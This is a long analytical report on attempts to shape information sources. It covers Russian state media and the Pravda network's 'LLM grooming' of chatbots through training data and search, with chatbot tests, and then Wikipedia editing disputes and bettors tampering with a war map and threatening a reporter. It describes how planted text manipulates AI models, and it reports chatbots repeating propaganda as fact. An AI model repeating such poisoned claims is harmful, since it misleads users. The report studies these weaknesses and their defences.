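State media matter more in languages with little other text online. They supply 17.8% of the web pages in Uyghur and 7.8% of those in Belarusian. Arrests have led many Belarusian Wikipedia editors to stop writing about politics, leaving less independent text to balance what the state publishes.

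State media can also influence answers through retrieval. Li and colleagues gave a model articles from different countries' state media while it answered questions about territorial disputes. Its answers moved towards the claims of the country whose articles it had been given. The effect was strongest for English-language articles, which governments aim at foreigners.

### Do chatbots repeat the Pravda network?

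The best-known attempt to influence chatbots from outside is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (Axios, 2025) reported that the network republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing its own. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. Researchers therefore suspect that the network is aimed at AI systems, a tactic known as "LLM grooming" after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots.

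*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports the most widely quoted test, in which NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers, debunked them in 48%, and gave no clear verdict in the rest.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure. Working from Britain and Switzerland on 22 April 2025, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each one to allow for random variation. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the link to support a false claim.

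The two tests took place within months of each other, so better models are unlikely to explain the gap. The choice of chatbots may explain part of it, since NewsGuard tested ten and Alyukov and colleagues tested four. The questions probably mattered more. Alyukov and colleagues included three claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and almost all the Pravda citations came from questions about very specific claims. They also criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, using obscure questions designed to get around safety filters, and counting some answers that included a warning about the claim.

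Alyukov and colleagues blamed "data voids", which are topics that reliable sources hardly cover. A chatbot that searches for such a topic may find only propaganda. They concluded that gaps in coverage were a bigger problem than deliberate manipulation. But a propagandist can exploit a gap, or create one by inventing an event, such as a battle, that reputable newspapers won't report on until someone asks about it.

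*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from Clare Melford's Global Disinformation Index (GDI), tested this weakness. GDI asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. One was that Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Both models repeated the contested claims in about 70% of 128 answers.

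That figure includes answers that named the source or added a warning. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, and Claude in 28%. As a share of all 128 answers, that is about 34% for Mistral and 20% for Claude. Mistral's answers to the Volnoye question also varied over eight attempts, from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as fact.

Other tests in 2026 used more ordinary questions or different false claims. In January, 11 chatbots repeated false claims about the news more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that chatbots did "surprisingly well" on 30 questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. NewsGuard researchers helped write those questions, so whether NewsGuard's staff or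 its critics wrote the questions can't explain every low rate of repeated falsehoods.

The largest test came in November. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), written by researchers at a NATO-accredited centre in Riga, analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by a hostile state 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these citations. Most of the others were to openly official Russian media and institutions, which the assistants rarely identified as state-affiliated.

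Those citations appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids can't fully explain them. The researchers mainly blame the way AI assistants choose sources in each language. The answers were generally factual, and an assistant can cite a state broadcaster without repeating a false claim. The Pravda network looks less important in this study than Russia's ordinary state media, which can appear in search results without hiding their origin.

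### Pravda in the training data

All of these tests involved chatbots that can search the web, so they reveal little about training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, looked at training instead. It found that Common Crawl contained 37 pages from the network's English site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

DFRLab then gave Llama 3.1, a large open model, the opening sentence of known propaganda articles to see whether it would complete them. The lab could not test Pravda because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network wrote most of its articles. Llama reproduced almost word for word an RT article with false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. But the researchers could not get the model to reproduce text from another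 Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

A page in Common Crawl may therefore have no visible effect on a model, perhaps because the developer filtered it out. A model that can complete an RT article may still label the claims false when asked about them. DFRLab's prediction that Pravda "will almost certainly skew" future answers is stronger than this evidence supports.

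Planted text can also reach AI systems through more trusted records. An earlier study, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), found Pravda links cited in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes on X. A developer who blocks the network's sites would still collect a Wikipedia sentence that relies on one of them.

### Which defences work against coercion

Developers can learn to recognise Pravda sites as sources of false material. A coerced correction, however, is published by a newspaper they have good reason to trust, under its own name and perhaps with a note that the editors have fixed an error. Most of the available defences were designed for false material from recognisable sources.

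Delaying a snapshot helps only if someone is free to undo the change before the snapshot is taken. Volunteers soon restored the article that French intelligence had forced Rémi Mathis to delete, so a short delay would have kept the deletion out of a training set. But the Wikimedia Foundation had to hide the article on ANI's lawsuit for more than six months, and a newspaper that gives in to a threat may never restore the sentence it removed. Copying articles in a random order doesn't protect against a lasting change either.

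Blocking unreliable sites works better against propaganda than against coercion, because a filter can remove propaganda but can't supply the articles that people were afraid to write. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian state propaganda out of the training text for TildeOpen, an open language model. One reason it gives is that Russian law punishes expression that departs from the state's position on LGBT rights, so Russian-language pages on the subject mostly give one view.

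Blocking sites has limits even against propaganda. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers that used those sites in search fell from 30 out of 34 to one. But the number that agreed with the false claims barely differed between the two conditions, at 10 and 13. The sample is small, but other sites may have carried the same claims. The Chinese scripted articles would be even harder to block by address, since 88% of the matching documents came from outside known government and news sites.

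**Comparing several sources** offers better protection if the sources are independent. Argentina's provincial statistics offices collected their own prices, so a developer who compared their figures with the national ones would have seen the conflict. Circular reporting would defeat this check in the river story, because a system would give the false version more weight as the news agency and Wikipedia adopted it. Developers would have to trace where a claim came from, and they have fewer independent publishers to compare as more publishers block crawlers.

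Wikipedia publishes its edit histories, and Common Crawl's older collections may contain earlier versions of a news report even if the newspaper has deleted them. A developer could search these records for damaging claims that disappeared without an explanation and send those pages to a person for review. Most of the changes would be honest corrections, though. Software can't tell from the text whether an editor received a threat or a phone call pointing out a mistake, so somebody would have to ask the reporter, who may be too frightened to answer.

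A chatbot could also give both versions, saying that the newspaper first reported oil in the river and later changed its account. The pipeline company would then gain less from its threat, because the original claim would remain visible. But the chatbot would also keep repeating claims that newspapers were right to withdraw. John Seigenthaler, whom Wikipedia once falsely called a suspect in two assassinations, would not have wanted chatbots to mention that claim to everyone, even alongside the correction.

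## The American dispute over Wikipedia, 2025 and 2026

American critics of Wikipedia have published studies of its editors, planned to reveal their identities, questioned the Wikimedia Foundation's tax status and asked it for editors' names. Nobody in the United States has gone to prison for editing the site. Much of the argument concerns articles on Israel and the Palestinians, and people on both sides say the dispute matters more now because chatbots are trained on Wikipedia.

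### The vote on the Anti-Defamation League

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) is an American Jewish organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and publishes data on it. In June 2024 English Wikipedia's editors declared it an unreliable source on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, according to JNS's *Wikipedia bans 8 editors, 6 of them anti-Israel*. Editors settle such questions in a public discussion, where the quality of the arguments is supposed to matter more than how many editors take each side.

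Some of the most active participants had strong views. Jewish Insider's *Inside the war over Israel at Wikipedia* (2024) reported that one had posted more than 60 comments against the ADL and called Israel "racist". More than 40 Jewish organisations wrote to the Foundation that month urging reform, but the Foundation has long left decisions about content to volunteers, Jewish Insider (2025) notes.

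The ADL's complaint became stronger in January 2025, when Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee banned eight editors from the topic for misconduct. ADL (2025) named five of them as part of a "bad-faith campaign" against its credibility. However, an editor with strong views can still be right about a source, and the ADL has a stake in the argument because it has been investigating editors on a site that rejected its data.

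The vote itself was not pressure. Editors have to decide which sources to trust, and the ADL remained free to publish whatever it liked.

### Heritage's plan to identify editors

In January 2025 The Forward's *Scoop* described documents from the Heritage Foundation, the conservative think tank that wrote the Project 2025 policy plan for Trump's second term. Heritage employees had told prospective donors that they would "identify and target" volunteers they believed were publishing antisemitic content on Wikipedia. They proposed to look for patterns in editors' writing, search a database of hacked usernames and passwords, and use facial recognition software.

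The consultancy Beutler Ink pointed out in *The Heritage Foundation's Ghost War on Wikipedia* that the five slides gave plenty of detail about identifying editors but didn't explain what "target" meant. Editors therefore had to guess what Heritage would do after identifying them.

This plan was pressure under the test used for the earlier cases, because even an editor who wrote only accurate sentences would have had to worry about it. No published account shows that Heritage used any of these methods or exposed anyone. Heritage wrote the slides to raise money and may have promised more than it could deliver. But once the plan was public, it could frighten editors whether or not Heritage carried it out. In *Heritage Foundation Presentation Details Plans To Doxx And Target Wikipeda Editors*, Moody also worried that other groups would copy the method if it made editors stop writing.

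Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia Editors Blacklist Heritage Foundation* (2025) reported that Wikipedia editors blacklisted the Heritage Foundation's website in March 2025. Clicking a link reveals the visitor's IP address to the site's owner, so the blacklist gave editors who check citations some protection. But it punished a source for its behaviour, whether or not its publications were accurate. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Prepares for 'Increase in Threats' to US Editors* reported that the Wikimedia Foundation said it would probably give American editors protections it had developed for people in authoritarian countries.

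### The evidence that editors coordinated

In March 2025 the ADL published *Editing for Hate*, a study that accused about 30 Wikipedia editors of coordinating to play down Palestinian violence and antisemitism and to give more prominence to criticism of Israel. The editors had changed 10,000 articles related to the conflict. They were up to 18 times more active in group communications than comparable groups, according to an ADL press release.

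KVIA, an American television station, described two of the three comparison groups. One worked on articles about relations between the United States and China, and the other had edited the article on the Israel-Hamas war without breaking Wikipedia's rules.

These figures show that the 30 editors were very busy and talked to each other a lot. But people who work on the same disputed articles have to argue on the same talk pages, so heavy communication is weak evidence of a secret agreement. The ADL also compared editors it already suspected with editors it did not. Researchers whose work the ADL had cited wrote in The Forward that its method was faulty and that the ADL had made their findings sound more damning than they were.

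The critics have better evidence from outside Wikipedia. Tech for Palestine, a pro-Palestinian group, ran a channel on Discord, a chat service, where members discussed Wikipedia from February to September 2024. Jewish Journal announced in *Gaming the Wiki System* that it would publish 244 pages of screenshots from the channel. A source told the newspaper that at least 12 people in the channel had knowingly broken Wikipedia's rules.

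One of those rules forbids canvassing, which means recruiting people to sway a discussion. Suppose eight editors are debating a sentence and split five to three. If the three quietly invite four friends, their side now appears to have a majority of seven to five, although nobody has offered new evidence.

The Arbitration Committee examined the editors named in the dossier and took no action against several who had made only a handful of edits. It banned two editors sitewide for coordinating off Wikipedia, based on evidence from outside the Discord channel, according to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia's Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct*. These bans are stronger evidence than the ADL's statistics because the committee saw private material and had no obvious reason to embarrass Wikipedia.

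Tech for Palestine's *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026) replies that the ADL's own data show only 260 edits over eight months, none of them in the core articles on the conflict. JNS puts the number of articles edited at more than a hundred. Both figures can be right, since together they imply an average of fewer than three edits per article. The group did engage in some forbidden coordination, but it was too small to explain the general slant that the ADL alleges.

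The ADL's study was harsh and statistically weak, but publishing it was criticism, which the Foundation was free to answer or ignore. It could ignore American officials less easily. In response to the study, the Foundation said it "categorically" condemned antisemitism, according to the Pittsburgh Jewish Chronicle's *Et tu, Wikipedia?*.

### The prosecutor's letter

On 24 April 2025 Ed Martin, the interim US attorney for the District of Columbia, sent the Foundation a four-page letter. He accused it of "allowing foreign actors to manipulate information and spread propaganda to the American public". He gave it until 15 May to answer twelve questions on matters including its editorial practices and its defences against foreign influence. He also said he wanted to determine whether it was breaking the conditions of its tax exemption.

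Without the exemption, American donors could no longer deduct their gifts from their taxable income. ABS-CBN's *Trump's DC prosecutor accuses Wikipedia of 'information manipulation'* reported that Martin wrote on X that week, "Hey Wikipedia: you can run but you can't hide!"

The threat to the Wikimedia Foundation's tax exemption was weaker than it looked. The Free Press' *Trump Prosecutor Threatens Wikipedia* pointed out that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) normally handles such inquiries. Removing an exemption is slow and difficult, according to *Feds aiming for WMF's nonprofit status* (Bri, Oltrepier and colleagues, 2025). Federal law also bars the president and other senior executive branch officials from asking the IRS to investigate a particular taxpayer.

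Foreign governments do try to influence Wikipedia, so it was fair for Martin to ask how the Foundation detects them. But raising the question alongside the tax exemption put pressure on the Foundation, because it could lose money even if Wikipedia's articles were accurate. The Washington Post had reported that Martin appeared more than 150 times on the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik between 2016 and 2024. Those appearances make his concern about foreign propaganda look selective, but his questions still deserved answers.

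The Foundation replied publicly that Wikipedia's articles exist "to inform, not persuade" and that nearly 260,000 volunteers moderate them openly. It said it would explain how the site works "in the appropriate forum".

Later that month, 23 members of Congress from both parties also wrote to the Foundation, relying on the ADL's study. They asked when Wikipedia verifies the identities of editors who work on sensitive subjects. They said they were concerned partly because Wikipedia is important to search engines and large language models.

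### Congress asks for names

On 27 August 2025 James Comer and Nancy Mace, two Republicans on the House Oversight Committee, asked the Wikimedia Foundation for records going back to January 2023. They wanted its analysis of foreign manipulation and of bias against Israel, and its policies on neutrality. They also asked for records identifying every editor the Arbitration Committee had acted against, "such as names, IP addresses, registration dates, user activity logs" (House Oversight Committee, 2025). The Foundation had two weeks to reply.

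Comer and Mace cited the ADL's study and DFRLab's work on the pro-Kremlin Pravda network. They said the network was manipulating Wikipedia and news outlets "relied on for training AI chatbots". AI training was therefore part of the official justification for the inquiry.

Congress may legitimately ask how a foreign government manipulates a site so many Americans read. The Foundation could answer with statistics, policies and examples of accounts it has caught. Editors can also remove a link to a Pravda site without knowing who added it. But a request for names threatens individual editors, who may have to worry about a job or relatives abroad.

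The letter only asked for cooperation, but House committees can issue a subpoena if a request is refused. That made it closer to pressure than the ADL's study was, though less coercive than the Indian and Portuguese court orders. The Foundation may have had little to hand over, because it keeps little information about editors.

The request could also have made it harder for Wikipedia to discipline its editors. If a ban puts an editor's name on a list for Congress, arbitrators have a reason to be lenient with people who deserve a ban, and editors have a reason not to bring complaints. Molly White, who spent six years on the arbitration committee, wrote that such threats would make its volunteers' work much harder even if nobody carried them out. She also said that some of the people who try to expose and harass editors are now in Congress.

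The ADL welcomed the investigation. In The American Israelite's *House panel probing organized efforts to distort Wikipedia, including entries on Israel*, another critic complained that the Foundation neither reveals who its most powerful editors are nor overrules their decisions. That is a gap in accountability, because a reader who thinks an administrator is biased can see everything the account has done but can't check whether the person behind it has a financial or political interest. The Foundation could narrow the gap by verifying some people's interests in confidence, without giving politicians a list.

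### Grokipedia and Jimmy Wales

In early 2025 Elon Musk renewed his attacks on Wikipedia after it described a gesture he made at Trump's inauguration, which many people took for a Nazi salute. He wrote "Defund Wikipedia" on X (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025). This was mild pressure, because he was urging people to withhold money over an article's content and donors could still decide for themselves.

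In the autumn of 2025, Musk launched Grokipedia, a competing encyclopedia written by his company's AI. Starting a rival is not pressure on Wikipedia's editors, and a good one might expose some of their mistakes. But an opinion piece in The Signpost (2025) argued that Grokipedia had brought back "top-down control of knowledge". Anyone who wants a sentence changed there has only one company to persuade or threaten, and Musk can overrule everyone who works for it.

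In November 2025, Jimmy Wales called for changes to the "Gaza genocide" article. Editors felt free to refuse him, so his demand was criticism rather than pressure. Tech for Palestine calls it an abuse of power and points to a $900,000 prize he received from an Israeli foundation. The prize might explain his opinion, but it would not force any editor to accept it.

Wales's seat on the Wikimedia Foundation's board matters more, because the Foundation can ban editors, as it did in the Middle East and North Africa in 2022. An editor who argues with Wales is arguing with a trustee of the organization that can ban them. Nothing suggests that he used or mentioned that power. Tech for Palestine wants him to leave the board and says that he intervened again in November 2026, over the article on Zionism.

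### The ban on Larry Sanger

Larry Sanger, who founded Wikipedia with Wales, returned to the site in the autumn of 2025 with a list of proposed reforms. In 2026 he proposed a "WikiProject Intellectual Diversity", a group of editors who would try to change how Wikipedia represents different viewpoints, and asked his 90,000 followers on X to support it. The editors banned him on 22 June.

*An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the administrator's reasons for the ban. Editors broadly agreed that Sanger had canvassed and was not there to build the encyclopedia. Many also feared that his actions amounted to calls for "outing", Wikipedia's word for revealing an editor's identity. Some favoured a lighter penalty, such as keeping him out of policy discussions, but not enough editors supported it. The first administrator closed the discussion too early, so a second had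 to reimpose the ban about ten hours later.

In *I co-founded Wikipedia, but an anonymous mob runs the show* (2026), Sanger argues that a small clique of administrators banned him for trying to reform the site. One editor who opposed the ban compared it to punishing a crime before anyone commits it. Another editor said he voted for the ban because Sanger was making "credible threats" to endanger Wikipedia and its editors. DT Next's *Editing ban* quotes Dariusz Jemielniak, a former trustee of the Foundation, as saying that Sanger "wasn't editing, he just started to boss around".

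The canvassing charge is the strongest. Critics rightly object when pro-Palestinian activists recruit people on Discord, and the same rule has to apply when a co-founder recruits them on X. The outing charge is less clear, because editors disagree over whether Sanger urged people to expose administrators, which would be pressure, or only argued for a rule against anonymous administrators, which would not.

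A permanent ban still looks severe for someone with almost no other blocks on his record, and the hurried first closure made the ban easy to attack. Sanger still published his account in the *Washington Examiner* two weeks later. The ban also gave conservatives another reason to bring up AI. Berrien reported in *Wikipedia Silences Own Founder's Attempt To Moderate* that critics argue Wikipedia's liberal bias is now being "baked directly into the AI engines" that people use.

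### The ADL's second report

On 15 October 2026 the ADL published *Damage Done*, which argues that Wikipedia banned editors without repairing their work. Its main example is an account called Iskandar323. The Arbitration Committee banned the account from the topic in January 2025, and by March 2026 it was off Wikipedia entirely.

ADL researchers looked at the account's edits to six articles, including "Hamas", "Zionism" and "Gaza war". Edelson (2026) reports in *טבח ה-7 באוקטובר, חמאס ומשפחת ביבס*, on the Israeli news site ynet, that 346 of the 382 edits they could trace (91%) were still in place in August. Edelson notes that this does not mean each of those edits was wrong.

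The 91% figure also needs to be compared with how often experienced editors' changes to these articles normally last that long. A normal rate of 90% would make this account's result ordinary, while a rate of 50% could mean that someone was protecting its edits. Without the normal rate, the figure shows only that Wikipedia's editors did not undo most of the edits after the ban.

The ADL also counted 19 accounts that were still shaping articles on Israel and the Palestinians, 11 of them new to its list. The 11 accounts new to the list had made the latest edit to about 60% of 229 articles that at least two of the 19 had edited. The latest edit to a long article may only correct a comma, so Israel National News' *ADL* (2026) is wrong to treat it as "effectively the page's current text". Frequent editors are also more likely to have made the latest edit.

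The ADL's individual examples are more persuasive than its totals. On 10 October 2023, three days after the Hamas attack, Iskandar323 moved most of the "Hamas" article's material on antisemitism, human shields and human rights abuses to a separate page called "Criticism of Hamas", saying the article was too long. At the time, the main article was getting close to a million views a day and the separate page only thousands.

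That November the account removed about 24,400 characters from the article on the Gaza war in two edits. The deleted text included evidence of sexual violence and descriptions of victims who had been bound and burned. Silbiger (2026), in *Wikipedia*, a Montreal Jewish News article that strongly supports the ADL, reports that another editor reversed the larger deletion. Later edits removed the material again, and the detailed forensic account is still missing. The banned editor is therefore only partly responsible for the omission, and reversing that editor's edits might not restore the account.

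Tech for Palestine says that no claim in either ADL report passed its checks, and that the ADL did not find a single false fact. That reply doesn't address the strongest criticism, which is that moving a true and important passage to a page few people read can mislead readers without adding a false sentence. Long articles do need to be shortened, though, and Wikipedia has a separate article on the sexual violence of 7 October. The fair question is whether the main article's summary gives readers an accurate idea of what happened, which counting edits can't show.

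The ADL wants the Foundation to verify the identities of people who edit sensitive subjects and to end anonymous editing, according to The Yeshiva World's *ADL Says Anti-Israel Edits Remain Online Despite Bans On Editors Behind Them*. The ADL cannot impose this, so the proposal is not pressure. But a register of names would endanger editors in countries like Belarus, and American officials have already asked for such names. A better proposal is for AI companies to disclose when an answer relies on Wikipedia, which would help readers trace a disputed claim without exposing anyone.

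Jonathan Greenblatt, the ADL's chief executive, justified the report partly by saying that AI tools learn from these pages. Tech for Palestine agrees that "the real target is AI", but blames the pro-Israel side, citing a $46.5 million Israeli contract to make chatbots more favourable to Israel. Edits that remain on Wikipedia are poor evidence for either claim, because AI models also learn from news reports and many other pages.

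### What changed in the articles, and who stopped editing

Some disputed wording is now closer to what the critics wanted. In a dispute that ran from August 2024 to November 2025, one editor repeatedly restored the word "reportedly" to the opening of the article on the sexual violence of 7 October, after at least four others had removed it. The opening now states directly that sexual violence occurred.

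The article on Zionism changed less. It states that Zionists wanted a Jewish state with as few Palestinian Arabs as possible. In February 2025 editors barred changes to that sentence and discussion of it for a year, according to Jewish Journal's *ADL*. The freeze has ended, but the main wording remains. Such a freeze can stop people from repeating an argument they have lost, but it also prevents anyone who finds better evidence during the year from raising it.

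Wikipedia has continued to discipline editors on this topic. In a later case, administrators banned an editor from the topic for 90 days over conduct on the Zionism article's talk page, then made the ban indefinite after reviewing the editor's wider record, according to JNS's *Wikipedia bans anti-Israel editor from editing articles on Israeli-Palestinian conflict*. The ban weakens the claim that Wikipedia protects editors on one side, but it does not resolve the ADL's complaint about the edits that remain after such editors are banned.

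The ADL's figures are the best available clue to whether editors left. It says coordinated activity by the original group fell by about 95% after its first report. Of the roughly 30 editors in that group, the ADL found eight still active and unsanctioned. Wikipedia had sanctioned six to nine others, depending on whether the ADL counted three site-wide bans separately. The remaining 13 to 16 or so had not been sanctioned, but were no longer active enough for the ADL to list them.

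Some of them may have grown tired of the subject, moved to other articles or opened new accounts, and others may have been afraid. Tech for Palestine says that some editors whose identities became public received death threats. It also quotes the ADL, which attributes the fall to "congressional scrutiny" and federal inquiries, along with Wikipedia's enforcement, the ADL's own reporting and media coverage.

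The ADL considers this decline a partial success. If the people who left broke the rules, Wikipedia may be better off without them. But the Arbitration Committee had not found any violations by at least 13 of the original group, so officials' demands may also have driven away people who had done nothing wrong.

The pressure has also cost the Foundation money. By July 2026, it was increasing its lobbying budget and advertising in Times Square, according to the summary of *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the Internet*.

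## Bettors who need a report, a map or a thermometer to change, from 2025

The people arguing over Wikipedia's articles on Israel care about the subject, but since 2025 other people have attacked records only because they needed one detail to change to win a bet. Someone falsified a map of the war in Ukraine in November 2025, gamblers threatened an Israeli reporter in March 2026, and in April someone seems to have heated a thermometer at a Paris airport. Only the reporter's case involved coercion rather than tampering.

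### How prediction markets settle a bet

A typical prediction-market contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract trades at 30 cents, traders are treating the event as about 30% likely. Monthly trading on two large exchanges, Polymarket and Kalshi, rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026, as Dai, Jia and Yu report in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026).

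Kalshi, which operates under American regulation, has its own staff decide which bets won by checking the outcome against sources it names in advance. Polymarket leaves most of this to outsiders. Anyone can propose an outcome and put down a deposit, and the exchange pays out if nobody objects within a period set at between two hours and two days. About 1.5% of proposals draw an objection, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026). Disputes go to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA, and voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens.

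The result of the vote stands even if it is wrong. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to an American minerals deal before April 2025. Bettors traded about $7 million on it. The contract paid out as a "yes", although the two countries had reached no qualifying agreement.

The people who propose and vote on outcomes rarely see the event themselves, so the contract's rules specify a source. The rules may name a map or a weather station, but often they refer only to "credible news outlets". A guest on WNYC's *How prediction markets have found their way into American politics* pointed out that the outcome can then depend on how one journalist words a story.

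A lot of money can depend on a small detail. In March 2026 Polymarket delayed payment on a contract about whether Ayatollah Ali Khamenei would be out as Iran's supreme leader by 28 February. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026) reported that traders had wagered more than $115 million and were arguing over the timeline of the attack. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem* reported a $354 million dispute in June over whether an agreement to end the fighting with Iran counted as permanent.

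Naming a resolution source therefore makes bettors' payouts depend on its wording. Someone who holds 100,000 "no" contracts collects $100,000 if a report supports "no" and nothing if it supports "yes". The reporter earns the same either way and may not know that the contract exists. In the burst pipeline example, one company had a financial reason to contest the word "reached". A contract on the spill would give hundreds of strangers a financial reason to want the word kept or removed.

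### The map of Myrnohrad

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research organisation in Washington, publishes a daily map of the front in Ukraine for lawmakers, the military and the press. Polymarket also used the map to settle bets. By mid-November 2025 it had nearly 100 contracts on the war, with almost $100 million at stake, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian war-tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket*.

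One contract concerned a single road junction in Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine that Russian forces were trying to take. Under the rules reproduced in Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohard by November 15*, "Yes" would win if any part of the junction was red on the ISW map by 11:59 p.m. Washington time on 15 November. In total, 576 traders traded $289,000 on this contract. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* puts total bets on the town at $1.3 million, which presumably includes contracts with other deadlines.

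Shortly before the contract settled, someone at the institute edited the map to show the junction in Russian hands, although nothing indicated that Russia had advanced there. Bets on "yes" that had looked hopeless earned a profit of up to 33,000%. The red shading was gone by the next morning. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* dated the false advance to just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, early morning in Washington. The institute dated the edit to the following night, which fits the contract's deadline better.

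Under the rules, "yes" would still win if Russia later lost the junction, so a brief false edit was as useful as a lasting one. The rules also excluded temporary errors in the map, so the traders who lost had a fair complaint. But outsiders could not be sure the shading was an error until the institute confirmed it, and by then the winners had been paid.

The Institute for the Study of War confirmed the edit on 17 November in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025). It called the edit "unauthorized and unapproved" and apologised, without mentioning betting. Staff had removed the edit before the next day's work began, and it did not affect later maps. On 18 November the institute took a researcher's name off its website and the map credits. An unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired the researcher, but the institute did not confirm this or say whether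 it had investigated.

The timing strongly suggests that the edit was meant to win a bet, but the motive is unconfirmed, and Responsible Statecraft did not identify a bet or a payment linked to the researcher. If an employee made the edit for private gain, it was insider tampering, and if a trader paid for it, it was also bribery, like Montesinos's payments to Peruvian television channels.

Some traders suspect earlier manipulation. They point to an ISW map of 29 October that showed Russia holding a railway in the city of Kupiansk just before another contract settled. Two rival maps did not show this. This is weak evidence, because mapmakers often disagree about a moving front and people who have lost money look for someone to blame. But the Myrnohrad edit makes such suspicions harder to dismiss, even when the institute's staff have done nothing wrong.

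### The missile outside Beit Shemesh

On 10 March 2026, during the war with Iran, an explosion shook woods about 500 metres from homes in Beit Shemesh, a city west of Jerusalem. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported in a short item on the paper's live blog that a missile had struck an open area and injured nobody. He relied on rescue services and video of the blast.

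Polymarket had a contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Its rules excluded missiles that Israel had intercepted, "regardless of whether they land on Israeli territory or cause damage". "Yes" would therefore win if a warhead had hit the ground, and "no" if the explosion came from the remains of an intercepted missile. A trader noticed that the Israeli military's daily summary mentioned no strikes, according to The Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), so Fabian's item became important evidence for "yes".

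That day, Fabian recounts, someone called Aviv emailed him. It was an ordinary error report, in which Aviv wrote that the city and the ambulance service had corrected their own reports to say the object was an interceptor fragment, and asked Fabian to update the article or explain why it was right. Fabian answered that, from what the military had told him, it was a warhead, and that a fragment would not normally cause such a large explosion.

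The next day, a person called Daniel made the same argument but wanted the change that night, and told Fabian that he would gain "a good source". On Thursday Daniel wrote again that *The Economist* was quoting the report, but his screenshot was from *The Economic Times*, an Indian news site. By then other strangers were asking about the missile by email and on the messaging platform Discord. Fabian looked up two people who had asked him about it on X and found that both seemed to bet on Polymarket.

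Someone then forged an email in which Fabian thanked Daniel, agreed that the missile had been intercepted and promised a correction. A screenshot of it circulated on X. The forgery could have persuaded token holders that a correction was coming, and it led other people to ask Fabian why he had not made the correction.

A journalist at another outlet also asked Fabian to change the report on behalf of an acquaintance, without knowing the reason for the request. The journalist then confronted the acquaintance, who admitted to betting on Polymarket and offered the journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian.

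The threats began shortly after midnight on Sunday 15 March. Someone called Haim set one deadline after another on WhatsApp and described Fabian's neighbourhood, parents and siblings. If Fabian made the group lose $900,000, Haim wrote, "we will invest no less than that to finish you". The same message combined this threat with a bribe, as in the "silver or lead" model, by offering him a chance to "end this with money in your pocket". Another caller posed as a lawyer investigating Fabian for manipulating the market.

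Fabian went to the police, who opened an investigation. He also published the whole story. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had "banned the accounts for all involved" and would give their details to the authorities. It did not answer the newspaper's questions about whether it could help identify suspects or knew of similar incidents. The threats stopped almost immediately after Fabian went public, according to Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information*.

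Fabian left the report unchanged. He told The Washington Post that he had considered giving in because the detail "doesn't really matter", but expected the bettors to come back with more demands if he did. A change would also have given one trader on the other side of the bet, who stood to win $1.6 million from "yes", a reason to demand the original wording.

Fabian told *The Atlantic*, in an interview that Techdirt quotes, that the affair had made him briefly doubt his reporting and check it with the military again. He now sometimes wonders, when he publishes something, whether people are betting on it.

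Fabian could still have been wrong about the missile. The military had no more information to give The Washington Post, and Fabian said he would not usually follow up on such a minor blast. The possibility of an error made Aviv's email reasonable, but it does not excuse Haim's threats.

### What a correction was worth

Published figures for the money involved vary widely. The Washington Post found that about $200,000 was at stake at the end of 10 March and that traders wagered another $7 million during the dispute. Fabian gave a total of more than $14 million, and Parameter's *Israeli reporter receives death threats over $17M Polymarket Iran strike bet* put it at $17 million. The Post's figures and Fabian's date from about the same time, so they were probably calculated differently. Counting both the buyer's and the seller's side of each trade, for example, would turn the Post's combined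 $7.2 million into $14.4 million. Later totals would also be higher because trading continued while the dispute was open.

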